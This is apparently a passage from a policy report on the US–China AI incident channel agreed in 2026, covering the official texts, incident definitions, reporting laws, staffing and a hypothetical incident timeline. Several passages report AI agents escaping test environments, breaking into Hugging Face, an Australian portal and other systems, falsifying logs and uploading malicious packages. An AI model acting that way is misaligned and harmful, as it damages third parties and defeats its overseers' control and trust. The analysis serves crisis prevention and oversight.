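He is probably right that the statement is a poor model for limits on AI development. It didn't require either government to stop doing anything it was known to want to do, and it included no way to check compliance. For a hotline, though, these features are encouraging, because they show that the two governments could agree to something that required little of them, even after a failed meeting and with the chip dispute unresolved.

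### Singer's case for talking now

Singer argues that 2026 is a much better time for talks than 2024, mainly because Chinese researchers now take extreme risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has developed its own tests for these risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to his company's. Singer also expects Chinese models to match Mythos before long, and Beijing would then have to worry about dangerous Chinese models too.

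Singer and McGuire both want narrow talks about safety, and both reject trading chips for safety promises. They disagree about whether talks can achieve much before the American lead grows. Singer thinks the two countries could already compare testing methods, as long as they withheld sensitive details such as how they get models to reveal dangerous information.

The weak point in his case is that good research does not always change practice. A Shanghai laboratory can run good tests without Chinese companies acting on them, or the officials who would answer a hotline reading the results. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building software exploits, the model refused none. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work either. American companies have had failures too, including OpenAI's in Australia, but these results make it hard to say that the two countries now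 handle the risks in the same way.

Around the time of the summit, Xiao, Cai and other Chinese scholars proposed narrow measures that do not depend on a concession over chips. Their proposals are some evidence against McGuire's view of Chinese motives, but weaker evidence than the behaviour of Chinese officials, since scholars do not have to negotiate what they propose.

### Talking because you are ahead

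Bessent has argued that the United States can talk to China about AI because the United States is ahead. This makes sense for agreements that slow development, since a country that is eight months ahead can give up a few months and still be in front.

But the same lead may make Beijing reluctant to negotiate. McGuire expects China to have little leverage in talks with a country far ahead of it, and Chinese leaders presumably see this too. There may never be a good time for both sides if Washington will talk only when it is comfortably ahead and Beijing will accept limits only when it has caught up.

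It is also unclear how far ahead is far enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, describes asking people in Washington this question and getting no clear answer. Many of them wanted stricter chip controls so that the United States could feel safe enough to slow down. Qian doubts that it ever would, because American anxiety does not depend on benchmark results. People worry about China's electricity supply, or about talented researchers going home, even though 87 of 100 leading Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025.

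Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" in September. If it closes anyway, on Bessent's reasoning Washington would have less freedom to talk just as Chinese models became as capable of causing a serious incident as American ones. That might be a real dilemma for limits on development, but applying the same reasoning to a hotline would be perverse, because the need for one grows as more dangerous models come into use.

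An AI system also does not have to be at the frontier to cause a crisis. OpenAI described its agents' breaches in Australia as not very sophisticated, and a model eight months behind the best could breach a hospital or a power company in the same way. A hotline would therefore be useful whether the gap between American and Chinese models is nine months, four months or zero.

### Whether a hotline escapes the argument

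A hotline would not limit either country's AI models, so the fear of slowing down largely does not apply to it. By Amodei's calculation, it would take zero months off the US lead. McGuire's main objections do not apply either, because they concern agreements that would constrain China's AI development. But his own history includes a warning that Washington and Moscow did not agree on their hotline until they had come close to nuclear war, even though it limited neither side's weapons.

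Suspicion about chips is harder to avoid, because either side can raise other subjects while officials negotiate a hotline. McGuire's rule that talks should exclude export controls would help, and is easier to apply to a hotline than to a broad dialogue on AI. But once the line exists, Beijing could still suspend it in protest at the next chip rule, much as it has left military calls unanswered, and Washington could suspend it after the next accusation of copying.

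Events in autumn 2026 suggest that these disputes need not prevent a limited agreement. American agencies accused Chinese developers of malicious copying on 8 September, and the two governments still agreed on the incident channel later that month, although agreeing to set up a channel is much easier than relying on it.

Lost trust matters most after the hotline is set up. An AI agent's logs would be better evidence than a denial that an intrusion was an accident, but they also contain model outputs, which are what distillation uses. The logs from one incident would probably be too few to help a competitor much. Even so, an American company that has spent months trying to stop Chinese laboratories from copying its models may refuse to give them to Beijing, at least in the first few hours, when they would be most useful.

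## What the two governments agreed from May to November 2026

The two governments took about four months to agree on an incident channel. Most American public statements about it came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who sometimes described a proposal, sometimes claimed that both leaders had agreed to something, and sometimes referred to a published text. News reports often treated all three as agreements. The differences matter because China can ignore a proposal or deny an oral claim more easily than it can disown a text on its own Foreign Ministry's website. Even after publishing a promise, both governments need people in their capitals who can send a message and act on one before the channel can work.

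### The Beijing summit

American officials were already considering a channel when AFP reported that experts wanted the two governments to discuss measures such as a hotline, as the Wall Street Journal's story and the officials' briefing of 10 May had shown. They had not yet offered one to Beijing.

Melanie Hart, a former State Department official at the Atlantic Council, told reporters that China had used the AI meetings of the Biden years mainly to gather information about the United States. Axios quoted her as saying that if Beijing sent technical experts this time instead of diplomats, "that's how we'll know that that's actually real."

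The summit ended on 15 May with few specific public commitments, according to CFR's *Trump Wraps China Visit* (2026). The two governments signed no text on AI. Bessent said they would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, and Trump spoke vaguely of "standard guardrails".

Two days later the White House published a *Fact Sheet* (2026) summarising the visit and what it called historic deals. Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement*, an agency report on it, covers Boeing aircraft, rare earths, beef, poultry, and new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. The fact sheet also said that Trump and Xi had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea. Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* points out that Chinese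 statements affirmed neither claim, which is a reason for caution when an American official reports what both leaders think.

The clearest result on AI was China's public confirmation that the two governments would hold a dialogue on it. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, told a daily briefing that the two leaders had had constructive exchanges on AI and had agreed to this dialogue. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), which the Chinese government posted on its website, reports no mention by Guo of a protocol, non-state actors or an emergency channel. After the May summit, Bessent's word was still the only evidence for the protocol.

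### The September talks in New York

The dialogue took another four months to begin. On 7 September, Chinese spokesperson Mao Ning responded to reports that talks might take place within weeks, saying only that the two sides were in communication about AI (Shao and Feng, 2026, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通* ["Foreign Ministry: China and the US are in communication on AI"]).

On Sunday 20 September, Bessent met in New York with He Lifeng, the vice premier who leads China's trade negotiations. Xi was due at the White House that week. Bessent told reporters after the meeting that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent compared the proposal to other cross-border activities in which governments benefit from being more open with each other.

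One government proposed the notification mechanism, but press coverage soon made it sound like more than that. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) attributes the proposal to both countries in its headline but to the United States alone in its text. It also quotes George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, who called the mechanism "the initial outcome" of the talks. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from China's official news agency, Xinhua, is much more reserved, with one sentence saying that the teams discussed the subject.

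Beijing said more about the meeting itself. On 24 September its commerce ministry said the New York talks had included the two sides' "first dialogue" on AI, held under their mechanism for economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, so this was the first dialogue only under that mechanism.

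Putting AI talks inside the trade negotiations has a practical advantage. The September round was the eighth, so the officials already knew each other, and they were senior enough to take a result to their leaders within days. But the same officials also argue about tariffs and chips, which makes it difficult to keep safety talks apart from export controls, as McGuire had wanted. Hart's question also remains open, because the American and Chinese news accounts of the New York meeting name only trade and finance officials. Technical experts may have attended without anyone mentioning them.

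### The two texts of 25–26 September

Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September. Xi said the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The written results came in two separate documents at the end of the visit.

The White House posted its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit at 11:29 p.m. Washington time on 25 September. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces its wording. The Chinese text, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is marked 18:16 the next day. If that is Beijing time, it came a little under seven hours after the American one.

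The sentences on AI run in parallel.

| Subject | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| What it will discuss | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
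| Channel | "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Washington and Beijing each published nearly the same promise on AI, which they had not done in May. The wording is so close that officials almost certainly negotiated it. The two documents differ more on other subjects. For example, the White House wrote that the leaders agreed Iran "can never have a nuclear weapon", while Beijing wrote that Iran should honour its own commitment not to develop one.

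"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. The White House document says Trump and Xi agreed to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese list of eight understandings contains no such agreement and refers to AI throughout. The two promises probably cover the same events, since the administration means the same technology. In its older sense, though, superintelligence means a system far more capable than any human, which would exclude every incident so far from the American text, including the OpenAI agent's entry into an Australian health portal. An official who did not want to report an incident could exploit the ambiguity, though it would be a poor excuse because the administration uses the term for all AI.

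The verbs also differ slightly. In the American version the two countries have already "established" the dialogue, while in the Chinese version they agree to establish it. The difference matters little, because both documents refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that the dialogue began in New York.

The American sentence said "by" November and the Chinese one said "in" November, so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American sentence. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the agency's news flash on the agreement, also put the next round in November. On 10 November Bessent was still describing the meeting as upcoming, and by then both texts required much the same thing.

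Neither text sets a date for the emergency channel, although the governments did set a deadline for their next conversation. They also avoided the word "hotline", though the headline of *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* compared the channel to the nuclear hotline. The Chinese document lists AI seventh.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs. Analysts it cited still thought the new working groups were important because they could help keep disputes from escalating. That mixed assessment seems about right for the channel. In five days, the governments had moved from an American proposal to a promise in both countries' official documents, but they had promised only to set up the channel.

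### Bessent's speech in November

The first sign of follow-up was not encouraging. On 6 November, Bessent and Greer, the US trade representative, spoke to He Lifeng by video. Xinhua reported that they discussed how to carry out what the leaders had agreed and that China complained about recent American trade restrictions. The report does not mention AI, although the AI dialogue belongs to the mechanism these three men run. They may have discussed it anyway, since the report is only a few sentences long.

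Four days later, Bessent told the anniversary dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that Trump's coming meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) carried a Reuters report of the speech, and a longer version appeared as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

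In May Bessent talked about non-state actors. By November he was also making the misattribution argument. The danger that the US and China might misread each other is the stronger reason for having a direct line.

He expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare how they test advanced models before release, which Singer had wanted them to do first, and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command". He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

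Neither September text includes the word "serious". In New York, Bessent had spoken of incidents that could affect national security, but the promise then published covered incidents without qualification. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds another limit, reporting that Bessent wanted either side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. Such a channel would be closer to a notification system than a hotline. It would suit an accident like OpenAI's, if the company told its government in time. It is less clear that a government under attack could use it to ask a question.

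Phoenix TV, a Hong Kong broadcaster, reported the same speech more tentatively. According to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) ("Bessent: US to focus on 'super intelligence' in talks with China during Shenzhen APEC meetings"), Bessent hoped that the two countries would build a channel together. This fits the September texts. Seven weeks after the agreement, the American official in charge still described the channel as something yet to be built.

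The state-run newspaper China Daily gave the Chinese reply in an editorial on 12 November. The editorial supported dialogue and agreed that the two countries should guard against misuse, but it accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting exports of technology to China. Four days later the United States tightened its chip controls again.

### The meeting in Shenzhen

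Trump and Xi met on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The new chip rule was three days old, and China's foreign and commerce ministries had both objected to it. According to Global Times (2026), Xi nevertheless called on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He had said almost the same at the Shanghai conference in July. VOA quotes Trump as saying of super intelligence at the summit that "we have to watch it", though he has also rejected any "globalist regulation" of it.

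The next day, Bessent reported a more specific result, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He ranked this among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes his remarks at some length. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement.

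Bessent also described the commitment in more than one way. His opening words cover any military decision made by AI, including a drone's choice of target. He then said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that neither side should launch a major operation without a human being involved. These later versions are much weaker, because they would allow automated defences to exchange small attacks without anyone's approval, the kind of exchange that worried Jiang. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough.

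Xi may have agreed to this in private, since Bessent had just returned from the trip and the idea extends Xi's 2024 statement with Biden on nuclear weapons. Bessent may also have heard Xi's familiar line about human control and applied it to the armed forces. The Chinese account of the meeting doesn't mention military uses of AI. Washington had already attributed views on North Korea to both leaders in May, and a preference for the term "super intelligence" in September, but the Chinese documents repeated neither. These omissions don't show that Beijing rejects the claim, but until it says something similar in its own name, the claim is weaker than the 2024 statement, even though it covers far more.

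In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. He saw no conflict with the agreement, since a promise to keep humans involved does not slow either country's research.

### The dialogue due on 27 November

Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed the next AI dialogue for 27 November and that officials were preparing it through the trade mechanism. The report is not wholly reliable, because it says the two sides agreed in September to meet again in the fourth quarter, whereas both official texts name November.

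News searches in English and Chinese up to early December found no report that the meeting took place or produced a result. Officials may have met quietly or postponed the meeting, or the newspaper may have had the wrong date. The governments might also count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said that their conversation would advance the dialogue. A photo caption in Gilad Abiri's column for the Chinese magazine Caixin is slight evidence against this last explanation. On 24 November, five days after Shenzhen, it still described the dialogue as due that month, although the caption may have been out of date.

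A postponement looks more likely than a secret meeting. China's commerce ministry announced the New York dialogue within four days, and the two governments have publicised similar meetings since. In late November, an agriculture working group they had launched in September held its first session, over two days in Beijing. UA.News' *China and US hold first agricultural trade talks* relays the Chinese ministry's account of it. Officials who were willing to announce a meeting about farm regulations had little obvious reason to hide one about AI safety. Still, a week or so without an announcement is not long, and AI incidents are a more sensitive subject than farm products.

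If there was a delay, the chip rule is an obvious possible cause, but there is no direct evidence for it. China's commerce ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders, and it threatened countermeasures. On 24 November, however, the ministry extended its pause on export curbs for gallium and other minerals. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reads this as a sign that Beijing was keeping to the trade truce for the time being. A government willing to do this could presumably also have sent officials to an AI meeting.

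Neither government has announced that the channel promised in September is operating, and on 17 November EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff it.

Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could use it to announce that the channel is open or to set a new date for the dialogue, but according to AsiaOne they also have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the trade truce.

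## What the channel must specify to work

The September agreement promises a channel for AI incidents but does not define an incident. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, noticed the gap before the leaders met in Shenzhen. In written comments in The Straits Times, he asked whether the text covered a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and "who sits at each end". Neither government has answered him in public.

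An official who learns that an AI agent has got into a foreign power company needs to know whether to report it, to whom and in what form. If the two governments have not agreed on this beforehand, officials will spend the first hours of the emergency working it out.

### Which events to report

The most likely trigger is a runaway AI agent. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, expects one trigger to be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. In the same article, Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like OpenAI's in Australia would fit Triolo's description but not Chan's.

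The most detailed public proposal, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, is closer to Chan's view. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh published its provisional recommendations for the think tank IAPS after the Beijing summit. They define an incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". This covers malfunctions, misuse by criminals and thefts by outsiders, but excludes problems that build up slowly. They would use a different channel for hostile acts clearly attributable to a state.

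That last exclusion makes sense, since no government will report its own spying. But in the first hours after an intrusion, the victim often cannot tell who was responsible, so the channel would have to accept reports of any serious intrusion until someone had established that a state was behind it.

A stolen model is dangerous because a thief who has its weights (the numbers that training produces) can run it without the developer's safeguards. Reporting the theft is also awkward, because Washington would be telling Beijing that a valuable American model had been stolen when Beijing might be a suspect or an interested buyer.

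A market crash is the weakest of Wu's three examples. It could take weeks to establish that AI had caused one, and finance officials in the two countries already talk to each other.

In late August, Chinese state television asked for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and mere technological competition. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) starts from this distinction and recommends that the two countries first agree on a narrow definition of an incident and expand it later. Under a loose definition, Washington could report distillation as an incident, and the channel would become one more place to argue about copying.

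### How serious and how certain

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response, and applies them to ten incidents to see where they fail. Under the criteria, five incidents needed international coordination, two deserved an alert, and three needed no international response.

They found that rules often delay escalation too long because they require proof of harm. A developer may know that someone has stolen its model but be unable to see what the thief does with it. They therefore propose escalating at once, without waiting for confirmed harm, if a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, its weights leak, or its developer loses control of it. They compare this to the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even one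 case of smallpox.

The exercise also shows that applying the criteria still takes considerable judgement. One incident in the loss-of-control category, involving an autonomous agent, warranted only an alert. The criteria ruled out a case of military targeting because existing rules exclude military uses. A US–China channel that copied this exclusion would not cover the clash between automated defences that Jiang worries about.

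Numerical thresholds leave less to judgement. Under the EU's rules for the financial sector, for example, the criteria for assessing a computer failure include whether it has affected more than 100,000 clients or lasted more than 24 hours. Officials can apply such figures quickly once the damage is done, but they don't cover an agent that has just entered a power company's network and has not yet changed anything.

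A low threshold would also produce too many urgent notices. By July METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026). If every such incident triggered an urgent notice, duty officers would soon stop reading them closely. It would be better to send urgent notices only for incidents that could do serious harm in the other country, and put the rest in a routine summary.

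The first notice should go out on suspicion, and should say which parts are suspicion, because the facts may take months to establish. The number of AIs involved in the Hugging Face incident is still unsettled. In July the Los Angeles Times wrote that Hugging Face had noticed "tens of thousands of AIs" at its systems. A report by outside researchers in late August put the number at some 1,200, according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, but in October VOA was still giving Reuters' figure of nearly 700.

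### The company has to call first

A government cannot report an incident it has not heard about. OpenAI acknowledged the July break-in only after Hugging Face had disclosed it, and later cases followed the same order. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked a German wiki only after Reuters reported it. Outside researchers discovered that the agents had also hit RubyGems, a code library used across the software industry. The researchers said the agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages, while OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign". An official drafting a notice that week would have had to choose between the two descriptions.

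Triolo says both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* gives the lack of private-sector involvement as one reason to doubt that the channel will be used effectively. Elmgren and Koh agree that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start building the channel anyway because waiting for mature domestic systems might take too long.

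In the United States, the clearest duty to report comes from California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state may pass reports on to the federal government, but it must first weigh trade secrets and national security.

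The definition is narrow. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a loss of control or a theft of weights counts only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's agent in Australia hurt nobody, so it would not meet that test. The break-in at Hugging Face might qualify under a separate heading for models that deceive their developer, because the agents reportedly falsified logs. But Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

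New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give large developers 72 hours to report an incident. On the same day, California's emergency office must give the legislature its first annual report on such incidents, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Until then, there is little public evidence of how well the reporting duty works.

China's deadlines are much shorter, but they come from general cybersecurity rules. Under measures in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident, and most other network operators have four. The rules focus on the operator of the damaged network, so they may not cover a Chinese developer whose agent has broken into a network abroad. China's 2025 national emergency plan does list AI security incidents as their own category, alongside earthquakes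 and epidemics. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year, according to a Concordia AI finding cited in a September column in Jewish World Review.

If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might hear from the victim within an hour, while the developer could have 15 days to tell California, or no duty to tell anyone. The first message over the channel might well be a question from Beijing that nobody in Washington could answer. The channel needs to carry such questions as well as warnings, and U.S. officials need a way to put them to every major developer at once.

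Even a good reporting law cannot make a company notice what its agents are doing. Gilad Abiri writes in Caixin that incident notification applies only after something has gone wrong, and that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. It would be sensible to require monitoring that catches escaped agents, but the monitoring would have to begin well before release, because OpenAI's agents escaped during training and testing.

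### Who sits at each end

Finance officials have led the talks so far. In May China suggested that Bessent and Liao Min, its vice finance minister, run the AI dialogue, Laurie Chen of Reuters reported. She added that expectations were low because neither ministry specialises in AI. Bessent's quick access to Trump is valuable, but he is unlikely to know whether a log shows a malfunction or an attack, and he cannot monitor the channel all night.

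Elmgren and Koh suggest pairing diplomats with technical staff. On the American side, the State Department would lead, with support from CAISI, the major laboratories' main contact in government. On the Chinese side, the Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's leading AI regulator, or the CAC might lead. Elmgren and Koh think the CAC could pass a notice to technical staff without first referring it to political leaders. This is the most attractive part of the design but also the least certain, because Chinese officials have often waited for clearance before answering American calls.

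They would keep the armed forces out because political disputes tend to disrupt military contacts first. In September, Godek and Elmgren proposed using the existing defence channels for military AI in the physical world, such as drones, and adding military and civilian cybersecurity officials to the dialogue's subgroups. That division is reasonable, but an official may not know at first which channel an incident belongs in, so the civilian desk would need a direct way to reach the military one. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident involving nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

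### The message and the reply

California's reporting form is a poor model for an emergency notice. It covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the AI company was using the model internally. A power company abroad needs to know which of its systems the agent entered, which accounts and internet addresses it used, and whether it is still running. The notice should also give the time of the next message. Elmgren and Koh point to work by the OECD and others on classifying AI incidents as a basis for a standard template.

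The receiver must also know that the notice really came from the other government. AI can imitate an official's voice, so a telephone call is weaker proof of identity than it was in 1963. A digital signature would be stronger proof. The sender's computer adds a code to the message that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the receiver checks it with a matching public key. Officials could exchange the public keys in person and test them every week. A valid signature proves who sent a message, but not that the message is true.

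Acknowledging a message should be separate from answering it. A duty officer in Beijing should be able to confirm receipt within minutes without asking anyone, because confirming receipt concedes nothing. Without such a rule, a message may sit unread. OpenAI's email to Services Australia, for example, went to an inbox that staff opened once a day.

It is harder to agree on what the receiver must do next. Elmgren and Koh want a voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments. At the other extreme is a promise not to retaliate while investigating, which neither government would accept if it might be under attack. A workable minimum would be to acknowledge the notice, pass the technical details to the people who run the affected network, and send back what they find. LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to EconoTimes, that the two countries still lack a common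 understanding of how to respond to a notice.

### A report without blame

Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI suggested in May that the two sides set up a "no-blame hotline" to flag suspected AI incidents. A government could then report that a system in its country had caused an incident without the report counting as an admission of fault.

The rule protects the incentive to speak early. Without it, reporting an accident would amount to a confession, and a government that stayed quiet might never be found out. Gomez and colleagues cite long-standing international aviation rules that require investigators to study near misses without assigning blame, because pilots who fear punishment will hide their mistakes.

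But pilots don't usually mean each other harm, whereas a hostile government could use the channel to hide an attack. It could break into a power company, realise that the defenders were about to catch it, and falsely report a runaway agent. In the earlier example of 100 incidents, officials learned nothing from a call once attackers called as often as innocent governments. A no-blame rule makes calling less risky for both, so it helps only if it brings in many more honest reports than false ones.

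The two governments could reduce this danger by agreeing that a call would not count as an admission. This would protect only the report, not the act itself, so the receiver could still investigate, ask for logs and respond if the evidence pointed to an attack. A government that repeatedly claimed to have had accidents inside the other's most sensitive networks would not be believed for long.

Trump and Xi also cannot promise that nobody else will assign blame. The Center for American Progress notes that state attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. Company lawyers might reasonably worry that a frank report to Washington would be used against the company in state court. Congress would probably have to protect such reports before companies could rely on a no-blame rule.

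### Talking before the first crisis

On 25 September, hours before the White House published the agreement, the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group in California, posted *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The paper argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before such a crisis arrives. Elmgren and Koh also want regular exchanges outside emergencies to keep the channel ready for use, as daily traffic did for the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

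Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue to agree on definitions, share information about incidents, write the notification procedures and review each incident afterwards. The reviews matter because nobody will get the thresholds right at the first attempt. Marion Messmer (2026) of the British think tank Chatham House recommended in May that the two countries add AI emergencies to their crisis protocols and exercises, and thought this could lead to an AI hotline. The Center for American Progress suggested that the United States begin with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in and take questions from the Chinese side. This would be a good start because the facts are largely public and the United States would be the side explaining an embarrassing incident.

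Beijing tends to cancel regular meetings when relations worsen. Elmgren and Koh would place the channel within or alongside the AI dialogue, which is so far part of the trade talks. A tariff dispute could then halt the channel's meetings just when the two sides most needed practice. The duty desks should be able to keep exchanging test messages even when the dialogue is suspended.

### One incident, hour by hour

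In a hypothetical case, an American developer is testing an agent that escapes its test environment and enters the network of a power company in a Chinese province. Both governments have duty officers working at all hours, as Elmgren and Koh suggest. The timeline starts when the developer notices the escape.

| Clock | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The developer's monitoring flags an agent using a stolen password. It is 1 a.m. in Washington and 2 p.m. in Beijing. |
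| 0:15 | The engineer on duty stops the agent and saves its logs. |
| 1:00 | Staff trace the password to the power company. The agent had been inside for nine hours and had changed settings on two servers. |
| 1:30 | The developer telephones CAISI. |
| 2:30 | The State Department has checked that no American agency is behind the intrusion. |
| 3:00 | It sends a signed notice to Beijing with the account name, the addresses and the two servers, and says that the cause is probably an accident. |
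| 3:05 | A duty officer at the CAC confirms receipt. |
| 3:45 | The CAC passes the details to the power company. |
| 6:00 | The company's engineers have locked the account and restored the servers. |
| 7:00 | Beijing replies that the power supply is unaffected and asks for the full logs. |
| 24:00 | Washington sends a correction. The agent had also reached a third server. |

The exchange takes seven hours from alarm to reply, and only a few minutes of that are spent on the line. Almost every delay that could make the exchange fail happens before or after the message is transmitted.

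The developer might fail to notice the incident, as OpenAI did for nearly eight weeks, or it might notice and call its lawyers first. If it took the full 24 hours that California allows in urgent cases, and the government then needed the same 90 minutes, the notice would take 25 and a half hours to go out. If the lawyers decided that nobody's life was at risk, the developer would have 15 days, assuming the incident legally counted as a critical safety incident.

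The check at 2:30 could also go wrong if an American intelligence agency had its own secret access to the same power company's network. A warning would send Chinese engineers through the network looking for intruders, and they might find the agency's access as well as the runaway agent. The agency would therefore have a strong reason to ask for a delay or a vaguer message.

A warning could also describe how the agent got in. Rogoff's *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine* recounts that the models that attacked Hugging Face got out of their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. If the agent had used such a flaw to enter the Chinese power company, a full warning would give Beijing a hacking method that still worked on American networks, but omitting the flaw would leave the company open to the next intruder. Washington could send the account name and addresses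 at once and describe the flaw after the software's maker had repaired it. This would keep the method secret while it still worked, at some risk to the Chinese company.

The developer also has secrets to protect, since the logs might reveal what an unreleased model can do. According to EconoTimes, Chan has said that cooperation might begin with limited, nonsensitive technical information. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The first notice in the table meets Chan's condition fairly easily, but the 7:00 request for full logs does not, and a dispute over that request might outlast the incident.

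In Beijing, the warning could stop at 3:05 if the duty officer needed permission to acknowledge it, or at 3:45 if the CAC waited for political approval before calling the power company. In the reverse case, with a Chinese agent in an American network, the agent might run on a model that anyone could download, and the model's developer might then have no logs and nothing to report.

### What the public texts leave unsaid

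The September texts establish only that the channel is bilateral and for AI incidents, so nobody in this example would have known from them what to do. The warnings Bessent described in November would include the notice at 3:00, but perhaps not a question from Beijing if the power company had noticed first.

The public texts do not specify how serious or certain an incident must be to warrant using the channel, which offices will staff it, or what a message must contain. They also omit authentication, acknowledgement, the receiver's duties and any protection from blame. Neither text requires a company to tell its government anything.

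The two governments may have settled some of this in private. Secrecy would be sensible for keys and contact names but would not work for the definition of an incident, because the companies that have to make the first call need to know what to report.
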